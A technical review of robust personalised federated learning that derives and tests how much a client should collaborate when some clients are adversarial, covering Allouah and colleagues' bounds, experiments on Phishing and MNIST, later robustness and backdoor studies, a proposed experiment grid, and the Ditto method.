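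**Optimisation error.** The robust aggregate can differ from the true honest gradient by up to √κ·*G*, where *G* is the gradient dissimilarity. The client multiplies this by λ in every step, so after many rounds its parameters can be off by an amount proportional to λ√κ·*G*/μ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, which gives an error of at most

$$\frac{5L\kappa G^2}{\mu^2}\,\lambda^2.$$

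Each round multiplies the remaining error from the starting point by at most 1 − μ/(2*L*). If *L* is 100 times μ, less than 1% of it is left after 1,000 rounds. In their slides, Allouah and colleagues note that local training is best when only optimisation error is considered. There is a reason to collaborate only when the bound also covers error on new data.

The client trains on a mixture of its own loss and the others', but only its local risk matters. By the definition of Φ, the local risk and the mixed risk differ by at most λΦ for any model. This difference can arise for both the trained model and the client's best possible model, so the discrepancy adds 2λΦ to the bound on the gap between their local risks.

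**Sampling error.** The client minimises an average over examples instead of the true risk, and the gap between the two depends on how the mixture weights the examples. Setting λ = 0 puts all the weight on the client's own *m* examples, and λ = 1 spreads it evenly over all (*n* − *f*)*m* honest ones. The expression $1-2c\lambda+c\lambda^2$ from mean estimation appears again, but under a square root because the error here is not squared.

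Adding the parts gives Theorem 1 of the paper. Once training has run long enough, with probability 1 − δ,

$$\mathcal{R}_i(\theta_i)-\mathcal{R}_i(\theta_i^*) \le \frac{5L\kappa G^2}{\mu^2}\lambda^2 + 2\Phi\lambda + 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{1-2c\lambda+c\lambda^2}{m}},$$

where β is a measure of model complexity:

$$\beta = \sqrt{\mathrm{Pdim}\,\log(em/\mathrm{Pdim})}+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

In this theorem, δ is the chance that the bound fails.

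### An approximate rule for λ

Finding the exact minimum means solving a fourth-degree equation, so Allouah and colleagues simplify. They use the fact that $\sqrt{a+b}$ is at most $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, which splits the sampling error into a client's own part, proportional to (1 − λ)/√*m*, and a part that becomes negligible when there are many clients. They also replace κ by *f*/*n* and drop constants and logarithms. What remains is

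$$\frac{f}{n}G^2\lambda^2 + \Phi\lambda + (1-\lambda)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Pdim}}{m}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and dropping another factor of 2, gives the rule

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Pdim}/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The numerator compares the error of working alone with the cost of using other clients' data. If Φ is larger, the client should train alone whether or not there are adversaries. If Φ is smaller, collaboration pays, and the denominator determines how far the client should go.

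The table applies the rule to a linear classifier with 30 inputs, whose pseudo-dimension is 31. It uses the discrepancies from the hospital example (0.05 for the nine similar hospitals and 0.45 for the tenth) and an invented *G*² of 5.

| Adversarial fraction | Similar hospital, 128 examples | Similar hospital, 992 examples | Tenth hospital, 128 examples | Tenth hospital, 992 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
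| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |

Without adversaries, the tenth hospital should collaborate fully if it has 128 examples. Even a small fraction of adversaries makes it rely mostly on its own data, because it expects to gain little from the others. The similar hospitals gain more from collaboration, so they can tolerate more adversaries before reducing λ. Clients with more data are more sensitive to adversaries. With 10% adversaries, a similar hospital with 992 examples should use less than a third of the λ that one with 128 examples should use.

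### Why the rule jumps when nobody attacks

At *f* = 0, the rule sets λ to either 0 or 1. The tenth hospital should collaborate fully if it has 153 examples and not at all if it has 154. In mean estimation, by contrast, λ changes gradually with *m* even if all clients are honest.

The difference arises because the only curved term in the simplified bound is the adversaries' λ² term. Without that term, the bound is a straight line in λ, so its lowest point is always at one end, as in the analysis of Ben-David and colleagues. In mean estimation the errors are squared, so the bound stays curved even without that term.

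Part of the jump comes from splitting the square root. The original bound of Theorem 1 is curved even at *f* = 0, so minimising it directly gives a smoother result. The table compares the two results for different values of Φ, expressed as a share of 2β/√*m*, the threshold that the bound gives before the constants are dropped.

| Φ as a share of the threshold | Simplified rule | Original bound, 20 honest clients | Original bound, 500 honest clients |
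|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 98% | 1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Over 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a small federation, such as a group of hospitals, λ should therefore fall gradually as the clients become more different, even if all of them are honest. The jump appears only as the number of clients grows.

The bound is probably too pessimistic above the threshold as well. The discrepancy cost 2Φλ assumes that training moves the client to a model where its own risk and the others' differ as much as possible. But a small λ moves the client's model only slightly from its own best one. A smooth risk is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises the client's risk by an amount proportional to λ², as in mean estimation. A client above the threshold can therefore probably still gain a little from a small λ.

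### How much the answer depends on the bound

The λ that minimises an upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily minimise the error itself. In the mean-estimation example, different ways of limiting the adversaries' effect give quite different answers for the best λ, even with the same 600 clients, 100 of them adversarial.

| How the adversaries' effect is limited | κ | λ* |
|---|---|---|
| No adversaries | 0 | 0.74 |
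| Median, bell-curve data, worst attack | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Lowest κ that any rule can have in general | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Same κ, with a tighter inequality instead of the factor 3 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Proven guarantee for mixing, then trimmed mean | 4.6 | 0.13 |

The second row uses the shift in the median when 100 of the 600 clients are adversaries and all send huge values. The median then moves to the 60th percentile of the honest values, which on a bell curve is a quarter of a standard deviation from the centre. The last row uses the guarantees that Allouah and colleagues proved in *Fixing by Mixing*, including their numerical constants. The trimmed mean alone has a coefficient of 1.9 here, and the general bound for mixing raises it to 4.6. When they compared their formula with simulations, they used the general lower limit for the coefficient, 0.25, although their simulated clients used mixing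 followed by the trimmed mean. A client that relied on the proven guarantee would collaborate less than a quarter as much.

For classification, the constants matter even more. With 30 inputs, 128 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term of Theorem 1 is 3.7 at λ = 0, although the loss can't exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only at about 3,650 examples. The constants also change where the client should stop collaborating. With 992 examples, the threshold for Φ is 0.18 under the simplified rule but about 0.86 under the original bound. The tenth hospital has a Φ of 0.45, so it should train alone under the simplified rule but collaborate to some extent under the original bound.

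The rule also drops the factor *L*/μ², so λ depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose a programmer rewrites a model so that every parameter is twice as large but the predictions stay the same. All gradients halve, so *G*² falls to a quarter, and the rule gives a λ four times as large (up to the limit of 1). In Theorem 1, μ and *L* also fall to a quarter, so the changes cancel out. A client can therefore use the rule to see how λ changes when *f*/*n* doubles, but not to calculate λ from a measured *G*.

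*G* is hard to measure because it has to cover all allowed models. If two clients have losses θ² and 3θ², *G*² is 4 when θ can range from −1 to 1, and 400 when it can range from −10 to 10. Widening the range makes λ a hundred times smaller, although the clients and their best model stay the same. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues observed that *G*² can be so large in practice that error bounds based on it are uninformative.

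### Strong convexity and other assumptions

The optimisation error contains 1/μ², where μ is the lowest curvature of the loss, so halving μ makes the adversaries' term four times as large. μ is small when changing the parameters in some direction barely affects the loss, as happens when two of a hospital's readings almost always rise and fall together. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) describes a similar dependence on well-behaved inputs as a significant limitation of earlier analyses with corrupted data sources, including Duan and Wang's.

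The true cost of adversaries may be much smaller than the term in Theorem 1. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the error of any algorithm under full collaboration. With *B* = 0 it is

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2.$$

If κ takes its lowest value, the term in Theorem 1 at λ = 1 is 40*L*/μ times this limit. That is more than 40 times even for the best-behaved losses, and 4,000 times if *L* is 100 times μ. The best λ is inversely proportional to this term, so the analysis leaves the best λ uncertain by at least the same factor, except where it is cut off at 0 or 1.

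The theorem and the rule don't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex. Allouah and colleagues still tested a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the results can support the qualitative pattern but not the formula.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found that adversaries can affect more than the optimisation error. They studied stability, meaning how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest example changes. A stable algorithm performs about as well on new data as on its training data. For a shared model with a strongly convex loss and robust aggregation, they bounded this change by an amount proportional to

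$$\sqrt\kappa + \frac{1}{(n-f)m}.$$

Only the second part shrinks as the honest clients collect more data. An adversary that sees all messages can wait for a tiny change in an honest client's average and then send a completely different message. Boudou and colleagues proved that a leading robust rule can be this unstable for some convex losses when at least a third of the clients are adversarial. If the adversaries can only corrupt their own training data, the loss of stability is smaller, of the order of *f*/(*n* − *f*).

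Theorem 1 still holds because its sampling term covers every model in the family, including any that an adversary could produce, but this generality also makes the term large. A sharper analysis based on stability would probably include an adversarial term proportional to λ√κ, which is larger than λ²κ when both λ and κ are small. Adversaries could then affect whether a client should collaborate at all, whereas in the approximate rule they affect only how much.

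The analysis also assumes a particular form of estimator, which Allouah and colleagues note need not be the best one. It uses a single weight for the aggregate of all clients and gives the client's own data no special role in deciding which updates to discard. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) instead treats a client's few local values as verified samples and uses them to decide how to combine what the others send. That could help when clients fall into distinct groups, as in the model the paper studies, because a client might then use its own group's data and ignore the rest.

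### One training run per client

When clients estimate a mean, personalisation adds almost no computation or communication. Each client sends its average once, the server computes one robust aggregate, and each client mixes that aggregate with its own average using any λ it chooses.

The classification algorithm needs far more computation and communication, because the gradients in step 2 depend on the model the client has sent. Clients with different models can't share an aggregate, so each one acts as the server of its own training run. With 20 clients and 100 rounds, each client computes 2,000 gradients instead of 100. In every round the clients send each other 380 copies of models and receive 380 gradients in return. For a network with 4.3 million parameters, stored at four bytes each, the models alone come to about 6.5 gigabytes per round. Trying several values of λ multiplies the total.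 The procedure also gives every adversary a copy of every client's current model.

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't communication-efficient and present it mainly as a way to study the objective. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* offers a method for honest clients that needs less communication. The clients first train one shared model. Each client then receives a random sample of the pooled data, sized as a fixed multiple of its own dataset, and continues training on a weighted mixture of the sample and its own examples. For strongly convex losses, the method provably reaches the accuracy that the sampling error allows, and the size of the extra sample doesn't depend on λ or on the size of the pool. The client needs other clients' raw examples, which federated learning is meant to keep private, so the paper also proposes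 alternatives that don't share them. The method has no defence against adversaries, who could fill the sample with invented records.

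## What did experiments that varied all three factors find?

The formulas for λ come from upper bounds, so only experiments can show whether the best collaboration level falls when clients differ more, hold more data or face more adversaries. Allouah and colleagues compared many values of λ in two settings. They simulated mean estimation, where their formula predicts a value for λ, and trained classifiers on real data, where it predicts only whether λ should rise or fall. They published the classification results as curves, with few exact accuracies.

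### Estimating a mean with 600 clients

The simulation draws each honest client's true mean from a bell curve centred on 10 with standard deviation σ_h, and the client averages 20 values collected around that mean. Adversarial clients use sign flipping, so they report averages near −10. Flipping signs would change little if the true means were centred on zero. The defence is nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues measured the squared distance to the true mean and averaged it over 20 runs.

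They started from 100 adversaries, σ = 15 and σ_h = 2, and changed one quantity at a time. The table gives the λ that their formula predicts at each setting, with κ set to *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) as in their comparison.

| Quantity varied | Values | Predicted best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the true means, σ_h | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80, 0.73, 0.59, 0.44, 0.33 |
| Adversaries, *f* | 0, 50, 100, 150 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.59, 0.49 |
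| Spread of each client's data, σ | 1, 7, 13, 19, 25, 31 | 0.01, 0.30, 0.54, 0.65, 0.71, 0.74 |

The measured best λ followed the same trend as the prediction in all three series. When the clients were nearly alike, it was close to 1, so personalisation barely helped. The formula gives only 0.80 for identical clients because it allows for the worst attack that κ permits, and sign flipping was probably weaker. Identical clients' averages have a standard deviation of 3.4 around 10, so a sign-flipped report near −10 is about six standard deviations away and easy to discard.

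With 150 adversaries, the best λ gave half the error of a client working alone, as the bound predicts. Full collaboration has a slightly worse bound than working alone, so comparing only these two extremes would suggest that collaboration doesn't help.

The best λ rose with σ but never reached 1. Allouah and colleagues attribute this limit to the adversaries, but heterogeneity explains part of it, since the formula gives a best λ of 0.92 at σ = 31 even if every client is honest. At σ = 1, a client's own average has an error of only 0.05 while the true means have a variance of 4, so the client should rely almost entirely on its own data.

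The simulation uses a single bell curve, so it leaves out heterogeneity in which clients fall into separate groups. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* considers this case and notes that a small fraction of adversaries can still outnumber one of the groups. For example, 100 adversaries would outnumber any group of fewer than 100 clients.

### Classifying web pages and handwritten digits

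The classification experiments used two public datasets, Phishing and MNIST. In Phishing, the model decides whether a web page is a phishing page. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and the model identifies the digit or, in some runs, only decides whether it is below 5. The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, for the two-class tasks and a small neural network for the ten-digit task.

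| Task | Clients | Examples per client, *m* | Dirichlet parameter, α | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 20 | 16, 48, 128 | 3 | Sign flipping |
| Phishing | 20 | 128 | Several, up to 100 | Sign flipping |
| Phishing | 20 | 16, 48, 128 | 3, 10 | Tuned Fall of Empires (Auto-FOE) |
| Ten digits | 20 | 32, 64 | 0.5, and identical class shares | Sign flipping |
| Digit below 5 | 20 | 256 | 3 | Sign flipping |
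| Digit below 5 | 200 | 32 | 1, 2 | Sign flipping |

In the main experiments, three, six or nine of the 20 clients were adversarial. Honest clients used the algorithm described earlier, with mixing and the trimmed mean as the defence. They trained for 100 rounds on the ten digits, 150 on the two-class digits and 500 on Phishing. Each result is an average over five runs.

An intermediate λ did best on the ten digits with three or six adversaries, on Phishing with three adversaries, and on the two-class digits with 200 clients. In these cases a client had too little data to do well alone, but the adversaries did enough damage that it was better not to rely completely on the other clients.

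Full collaboration gave lower local accuracy than the best λ whenever there were six or more adversaries, clients' data differed strongly, or local datasets were larger (48 or 128 examples on Phishing).

Local training beat full collaboration when there were many adversaries. With nine adversaries, the shared model scored below 50% on the clients' own test data. That is very low for Phishing, where a client that always predicted its own more common class would score about 66% at α = 3 if the two classes are about equally common overall.

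With *f* = 9, the trimmed mean used as the defence keeps only two of the 20 values of each parameter. If the flipped values all lie on one side, the two kept are the honest values nearest to them, so the result is biased towards the attack. Mixing beforehand reduces this error, but less when honest gradients differ.

The mean-estimation formula gives a similar ordering. It caps λ at (*n* − 2*f*)/(*n* − *f*), which is 0.82 with three adversaries among 20 clients, 0.57 with six and 0.18 with nine. Even with nine adversaries, lowering λ from 1 raised accuracy substantially.

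### When does local training overtake the shared model?

On Phishing, Allouah and colleagues also compared local training with full collaboration for different numbers of adversaries. The more examples each client had, the smaller the fraction of adversaries at which local training became better.

The mean-estimation bound explains why. With *s* = σ²/*m* and *h* = σ_h² as before, full collaboration in a large federation has an error of about *h* + κ(*s* + *h*), again without the factor 3. Setting this equal to *s*, with κ = *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), gives the fraction at which the two options tie:

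$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{s-h}{3s-h}.$$

The table applies this to the simulation's default values, σ = 15 and σ_h = 2.

| Values per client | Adversarial fraction above which local training has the better bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 57 or more | 0% |

The threshold can't exceed one third, however scarce the data. These are worst-case figures, so the threshold would be higher under a weak attack.

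A client can still benefit from collaborating above the threshold. With 20 values and 150 adversaries, the fraction is 25%, just above the threshold, yet the best mixture had half the error of local training. The comparison on Phishing therefore shows when a shared model is worse than local training, but choosing how much to collaborate requires the curves over λ.

### Later studies that varied two factors

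Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, varied the number of faulty clients from one to all but one. Their method, LIGHTYEAR, has no server. Every client sends its model to all the others, and each recipient checks the models it receives on its own validation images. For each pair of images, the recipient computes how similarly a model's outputs respond to small changes in the last layer's parameters, then compares the resulting table with the one for its own model. It averages only the models that score at least 0.6 for agreement, and moves its own model towards that average by a step that shrinks by 5% each round.

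The table gives accuracy on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters divided by writer, with eight clients and a sign-flipping attack. BALANCE is another method without a server, in which clients compare incoming parameters with their own.

| Faulty clients out of eight | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 83.6% | 21.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 15.5% |
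| BALANCE | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| LIGHTYEAR | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 86.9% |

LIGHTYEAR worked even when most clients were faulty, because each client had its own validation data, which it could trust. No server could guarantee the same robustness. The validation set must be large enough to be useful, so data scarcity also limits this kind of defence.

Konstantin and colleagues didn't include local training, but the last column roughly approximates it, because with seven faulty clients the one honest client has nobody to learn from. LIGHTYEAR scored 80% to 87% there, depending on the type of fault, compared with about 91% when seven clients were honest, so collaboration added roughly 4 to 10 points. BALANCE's accuracy hardly changed with the number of faulty clients, which suggests that its clients mostly relied on their own data.

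Konstantin and colleagues consider Camelyon17 their most heterogeneous dataset because the clients' models agreed least on it. Its tissue images come from five hospitals that use different scanners. When faulty clients added noise to their models, LIGHTYEAR's accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 89.5% with one faulty client to 77.7% with four. On FEMNIST, it fell from 90.7% with one faulty client to 81.4% with seven. The two datasets also differ in the network, the number of clients and the noise, which was 80 times stronger on FEMNIST, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of heterogeneity. None of the three faults in the study (noise, sign flipping and random weights) imitates an honest model.

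In *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, He, Chen and Feng (2026) held the share of contaminated clients at 40% and varied the number of clients and the size of the task. LoRA adapts a pretrained model by adding the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. Their method, CLAIR, assumes that one of the thin matrices is nearly the same for all honest clients and that each honest client has its own version of the other.

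The server subtracts the models that clients fitted alone in pairs, which cancels the common pretrained part. Differences between honest clients lie along a few shared directions, while those involving a contaminated client generally don't, so the server can exclude such clients. Each honest client keeps its own estimate along the shared directions and uses the average over honest clients along all the others.

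If the server identifies the honest clients and the shared directions perfectly, the remaining share of the local error is

$$1-\frac{(H-1)(p-r)}{Hp},$$

where *H* is the number of honest clients, *p* the number of inputs and *r* the number of shared directions. With 50 inputs and two shared directions, three honest clients leave 36% of the local error and twelve leave 12%. In practice, estimating the directions adds an error of its own, and collaboration pays only when the gain exceeds that cost. The simulation's contaminated clients had random changes to their models and made no attempt to pass as honest. Because their share stayed at 40%, the design can't show how the gain depends on the adversarial fraction.

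*Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) varied data scarcity and heterogeneity, but did not include adversaries. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it raised the number of images per client from 100 to 500, with five classes per client. It then fixed the number of images and raised the number of classes per client from 5 to 40. Federated methods beat local training at every sample size, including 500 images per client.

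### Harm that average accuracy can hide

Some of the later studies test backdoor attacks, which make a model give the attacker's answer only when an input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model can still be accurate on ordinary data, so these studies also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) tested its attack against four robust training methods. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the success rate averaged 86% among the quarter of honest clients that the attack affected most. With 1% compromised, the attack affected every honest client. The success rate varied more between clients when α was small, so in heterogeneous federations an average over clients can hide severe damage to some of them.

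Heterogeneity can also weaken an attack. *BDPFL* (2025) varied heterogeneity and the share of malicious clients in separate tests. Under plain federated averaging, accuracy fell and attack success fell sharply as clients' data became more different. A lower attack success rate therefore does not necessarily mean a better defence, since the shared model may have learned less.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, giving each client its own last layer didn't prevent a backdoor when one of the four clients was poisoned. The attack success rate differed by only 0.017 on average between the attacker's model and the honest clients' models, well within the variation across the five runs. An experiment that measured only accuracy could have missed the backdoor.

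### How far the designs support the conclusions

The choice of attack is probably the largest weakness in the classification experiments of Allouah and colleagues. In the ten-client test by Ergisi and colleagues, the same defence withstood sign flipping but did no better than guessing under ALIE. A λ that works best under sign flipping may therefore be too high against a cleverer adversary. Allouah and colleagues partly address this by also running a tuned Fall of Empires attack, although they show the curves without discussing them.

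*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) found that the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of attack. It trained only a shared model, on CIFAR-100, and tested five attacks at two levels of heterogeneity with 10% to 40% malicious clients. At the lower level of heterogeneity, raising the malicious share from 10% to 40% reduced its method's accuracy from 42% to 38% under label flipping and from 41% to 8% under ALIE. At the higher level, accuracy under ALIE with 40% malicious clients was about 1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes.

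Other features of the experiments also limit what they can establish:

- **Few clients.** With 20 clients, the main runs tested adversarial fractions of 15%, 30% and 45%, and only the first is plausible for a real federation of that size.
- **A known *f*.** The defence uses the true number of adversaries to decide how many updates to average and how many to drop. Real clients don't know this number. If they allowed for nine adversaries when there were none, the trimmed mean would still keep only two of 20 values.
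- **Easy tasks.** Linear classifiers and handwritten digits need little data, which favours local training, and clients that differ only in their class shares lack one of the strongest reasons to personalise.
- **Fewer honest clients as *f* rises.** Part of the loss at *f* = 9 comes from having less honest data to pool.

The best λ was also chosen after seeing the results, so a client that had to choose λ in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

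The design varies more than one factor at a time, but over narrow ranges. The ten-digit runs combine two sample sizes with two levels of heterogeneity at several values of *f*, and the tuned-attack runs on Phishing combine three sample sizes with two levels of heterogeneity. Doubling *m* from 32 to 64 reduces sampling error by only about 30%. On a balanced two-class task, raising α from 3 to 10 lowers the average share of a client's more common class only from 66% to 59%. Such small steps make it hard to tell whether one factor changes the effect of another.

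### A grid that would separate the effects

A better experiment would use a harder dataset such as CIFAR-10 and combine these values:

- *m* = 32, 128 and 512 examples per client, the same for every client in a run
- α = 0.1, 1 and 100
- *f* = 0, 2, 5 and 8 adversaries, added to 20 honest clients whose data stay the same

The experiment would have 36 cells, with adversarial fractions of 0, 9%, 20% and 29%. At each nonzero fraction, it would test four behaviours for the added clients: silence, sign flipping, ALIE and the tuned Fall of Empires attack. The silent runs would keep the defence set for *f* adversaries, so they would measure how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

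Each cell needs local training (λ = 0) as a baseline, and collaboration at λ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Local training doesn't depend on the adversaries, so nine settings, one for each pair of *m* and α, cover all 36 cells. Collaboration has 13 conditions for each pair, one without added clients and 12 that combine four behaviours with three values of *f*. With four values of λ and nine pairs, that makes 468 settings, or 477 with local training. Five repetitions bring the total to 2,385 training runs of the whole federation.

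| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Local training at *m* = 32 and at *m* = 512 | The cost of scarcity for a client on its own |
| Full collaboration and local training at *f* = 0 | The net gain from honest partners |
| That gain at α = 0.1 and at α = 100 | How much of it heterogeneity removes |
| Silent added clients and no added clients | The accuracy that the defence costs |
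| Attacking and silent added clients | The damage from false updates |
| That damage at *m* = 32 and at *m* = 512 | Whether scarcity helps adversaries hide |
| That damage at α = 0.1 and at α = 100 | Whether heterogeneity helps adversaries hide |
| The best λ in each cell | Whether λ falls with each factor as the theory predicts |

The comparisons of damage are the least precise because each one combines four averages. If each average has an independent standard error of one point, the comparison has a standard error of two points, and only differences of about four points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Using the same data splits in all conditions would reduce this noise.

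The computing time is manageable. On the ten digits, Allouah and colleagues needed less than 72 hours for each pair of *m* and α on a server with two graphics processors, mostly using one. At that rate, testing nine pairs with four behaviours each would take up to about 108 days on one processor, or two weeks on eight. A larger network would take longer. *ByzFL* (2025), an open software library for testing robust aggregation under different configurations, could reduce the programming work.

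A pilot without adversaries could shrink the grid. It would need 225 runs, covering nine pairs, five values of λ (including 0, which is local training) and five repetitions. Abourayya and colleagues found that personalisation helps only in a narrow range of settings, where a shared model isn't good enough but other clients' data are still useful. If no λ above 0 beats local training for a pair when every client is honest, adding adversaries is unlikely to change that, so the experiment can skip that pair's remaining runs.

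The grid would still leave out clients that need opposite predictions for the same input, like the tenth hospital. A variant could replace α with the number of honest clients whose labels follow a different rule, for example with two class names swapped. The defence would then have to distinguish these clients from adversaries that poison their labels in the same way.

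## Does keeping a personal model close to a shared one protect accuracy?

The algorithm of Allouah and colleagues lets every client choose its own collaboration level, but each client needs its own training run. It takes less computation to train one shared model for everybody and have each client also keep a personal model close to it. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this approach that many later methods copied. Adversaries can still corrupt the shared model, so a client's accuracy depends on how close it keeps its personal model to the shared one.

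### Two models per client

In Ditto, client *i* looks for the personal model *v* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i(v) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|v-w^*\|^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the shared model with the lowest average loss over all clients. The pull strength ρ sets the price of moving away from $w^*$. At ρ = 0 this is local training. As ρ grows without limit, the personal model becomes identical to the shared one.

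The clients train both models at the same time. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model *w* to a sample of clients.
2. Each sampled client trains a copy of *w* on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. The client also updates its personal model, using the gradient of its own loss plus a pull towards *w*:

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(v)+\rho\,(v-w)\big].$$

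4. The client sends back only the change in its copy of the shared model, and the server averages these changes.

If the personal parameter *v* is 5, the shared parameter *w* is 3 and the pull strength ρ is 0.5, the pull adds 1 to the gradient, which pushes *v* towards 3. The personal model never leaves the client and has no effect on the shared one. With 20 clients taking part, Ditto transmits 40 sets of parameters per round, compared with 760 for the algorithm of Allouah and colleagues.

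A client could also fit its personal model only after the shared model is finished. For strongly convex losses, this gives the same result as training the two together. For neural networks under attack, it can give a worse one, as Li and colleagues found on FEMNIST when 20% of clients sent enlarged malicious updates. The shared model improves before it deteriorates, so a personal model trained alongside it can learn useful information from the earlier stage.

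### The best pull strength for a mean

For mean estimation, Li and colleagues use half the squared distance to the client's own average $\hat y_i$ as the loss. The best personal estimate is then

$$v = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,\hat y_i + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,w^*,$$

so a pull strength of ρ is the same as a collaboration level of λ = ρ/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 1 the client gives equal weight to its own average and the shared one, and at ρ = 3 it gives the shared one 75%.

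If all clients are honest and their true means follow a bell curve with variance τ², the best pull strength is

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{m\,\tau^2}.$$

Substituting this into ρ/(1 + ρ) gives σ²/(σ² + *m*τ²), the same best mix for honest clients as before. In the default setting of Allouah and colleagues, the best ρ is 2.8 and the best λ is 0.74. Li and colleagues proved that no other federated method does better on this problem, and that the same ρ makes the clients' errors as even as Ditto can. The result extends to linear regression if every client's inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled.

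For other losses, the weight on the shared model varies between parameters. If a client's loss has curvature *c* along one parameter, independently of the others, the weight there is ρ/(*c* + ρ). A hospital that has never used a certain drug has *c* = 0 for that drug's coefficient, so with any ρ above 0 and enough training it adopts the shared value, including any error that adversaries have put there. Small datasets leave many parameters almost undetermined, so a small ρ gives clients with little data the least protection from such errors.

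### Why adversaries hardly matter in the formula

Li and colleagues also derived the best ρ with adversaries present. They write *K* for the number of all clients and $K_a$ for the number of adversarial ones. In their model, an adversary's true mean comes from a bell curve with the same centre as the honest clients' but a larger variance, $\tau_a^2$. The best pull strength is

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{\tau^2+\dfrac{K_a}{K(K-1)}\,\big(\tau_a^2-\tau^2\big)}.$$

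The second term in the denominator is the amount the adversaries add to the heterogeneity term τ². With 600 clients and 100 adversaries, the fraction $K_a/(K(K-1))$ is 0.00028, so the adversaries' spread would have to be about 60 times the honest clients' spread to double the heterogeneity term and halve the best ρ.

The effect is so small because independent errors around the true centre mostly cancel. The sum of 100 such errors is typically ten times as large as one of them, and dividing by 600 clients leaves a shift of $\tau_a/60$ in the shared average. If all 100 adversaries instead moved their reports by $\tau_a$ in the same direction, the average would shift by $\tau_a/6$, ten times as far.

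The sign-flipping attack in Allouah and colleagues' simulation is coordinated in this sense. Honest reports lie around 10 and false ones around −10, so the plain average of all 600 clients' reports is about 6.7. The table gives the best pull strength under different assumptions about the same 100 adversaries.

| Assumption about the 100 adversaries | Server's rule | Best ρ | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
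| They behave honestly | Plain average | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| Independent errors, typically 20 from the centre | Plain average | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| All report about −10 | Plain average | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Worst case for a rule with κ = 0.25 | Robust aggregation | 1.4 | 0.59 |

The false reports are equally far from the centre in the second and third rows, but the best ρ differs by a factor of nearly four. A client that used ρ = 2.7 against the coordinated attack would have an expected squared error of 8.9, compared with 6.5 at the best ρ and 11.25 if it worked alone.

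The last row comes from substituting λ = ρ/(1 + ρ) into the formula of Allouah and colleagues, which for a large federation gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma^2/m}{\tau^2+\kappa\,(\sigma^2/m+\tau^2)}.$$

Here the adversaries' term is κ times the variance of the honest averages. With a good aggregation rule, κ depends on the fraction of clients that are adversarial, so adding more clients at the same fraction doesn't reduce it. In Li and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the adversaries' effect disappears as the federation grows.

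With a plain average, no fixed ρ above 0 guarantees a bounded error, because one adversary can shift the shared model by any amount and the personal model moves by a fraction λ of that shift.

### What Ditto gained, and when it lost the gain

Li and colleagues tested Ditto on several datasets. They divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, among 500 clients with five of the ten classes each. FEMNIST had 205 writers and 62 kinds of character. CelebA had photographs of 515 celebrities and a two-class task. The adversaries used label poisoning or model replacement. Each client chose ρ on its own validation data, knowing whether the attack was strong. The table gives the average accuracy of the honest clients.

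| Dataset and attack | Shared model | Local training | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% poison labels | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% replace the model | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| FEMNIST, 80% poison labels | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
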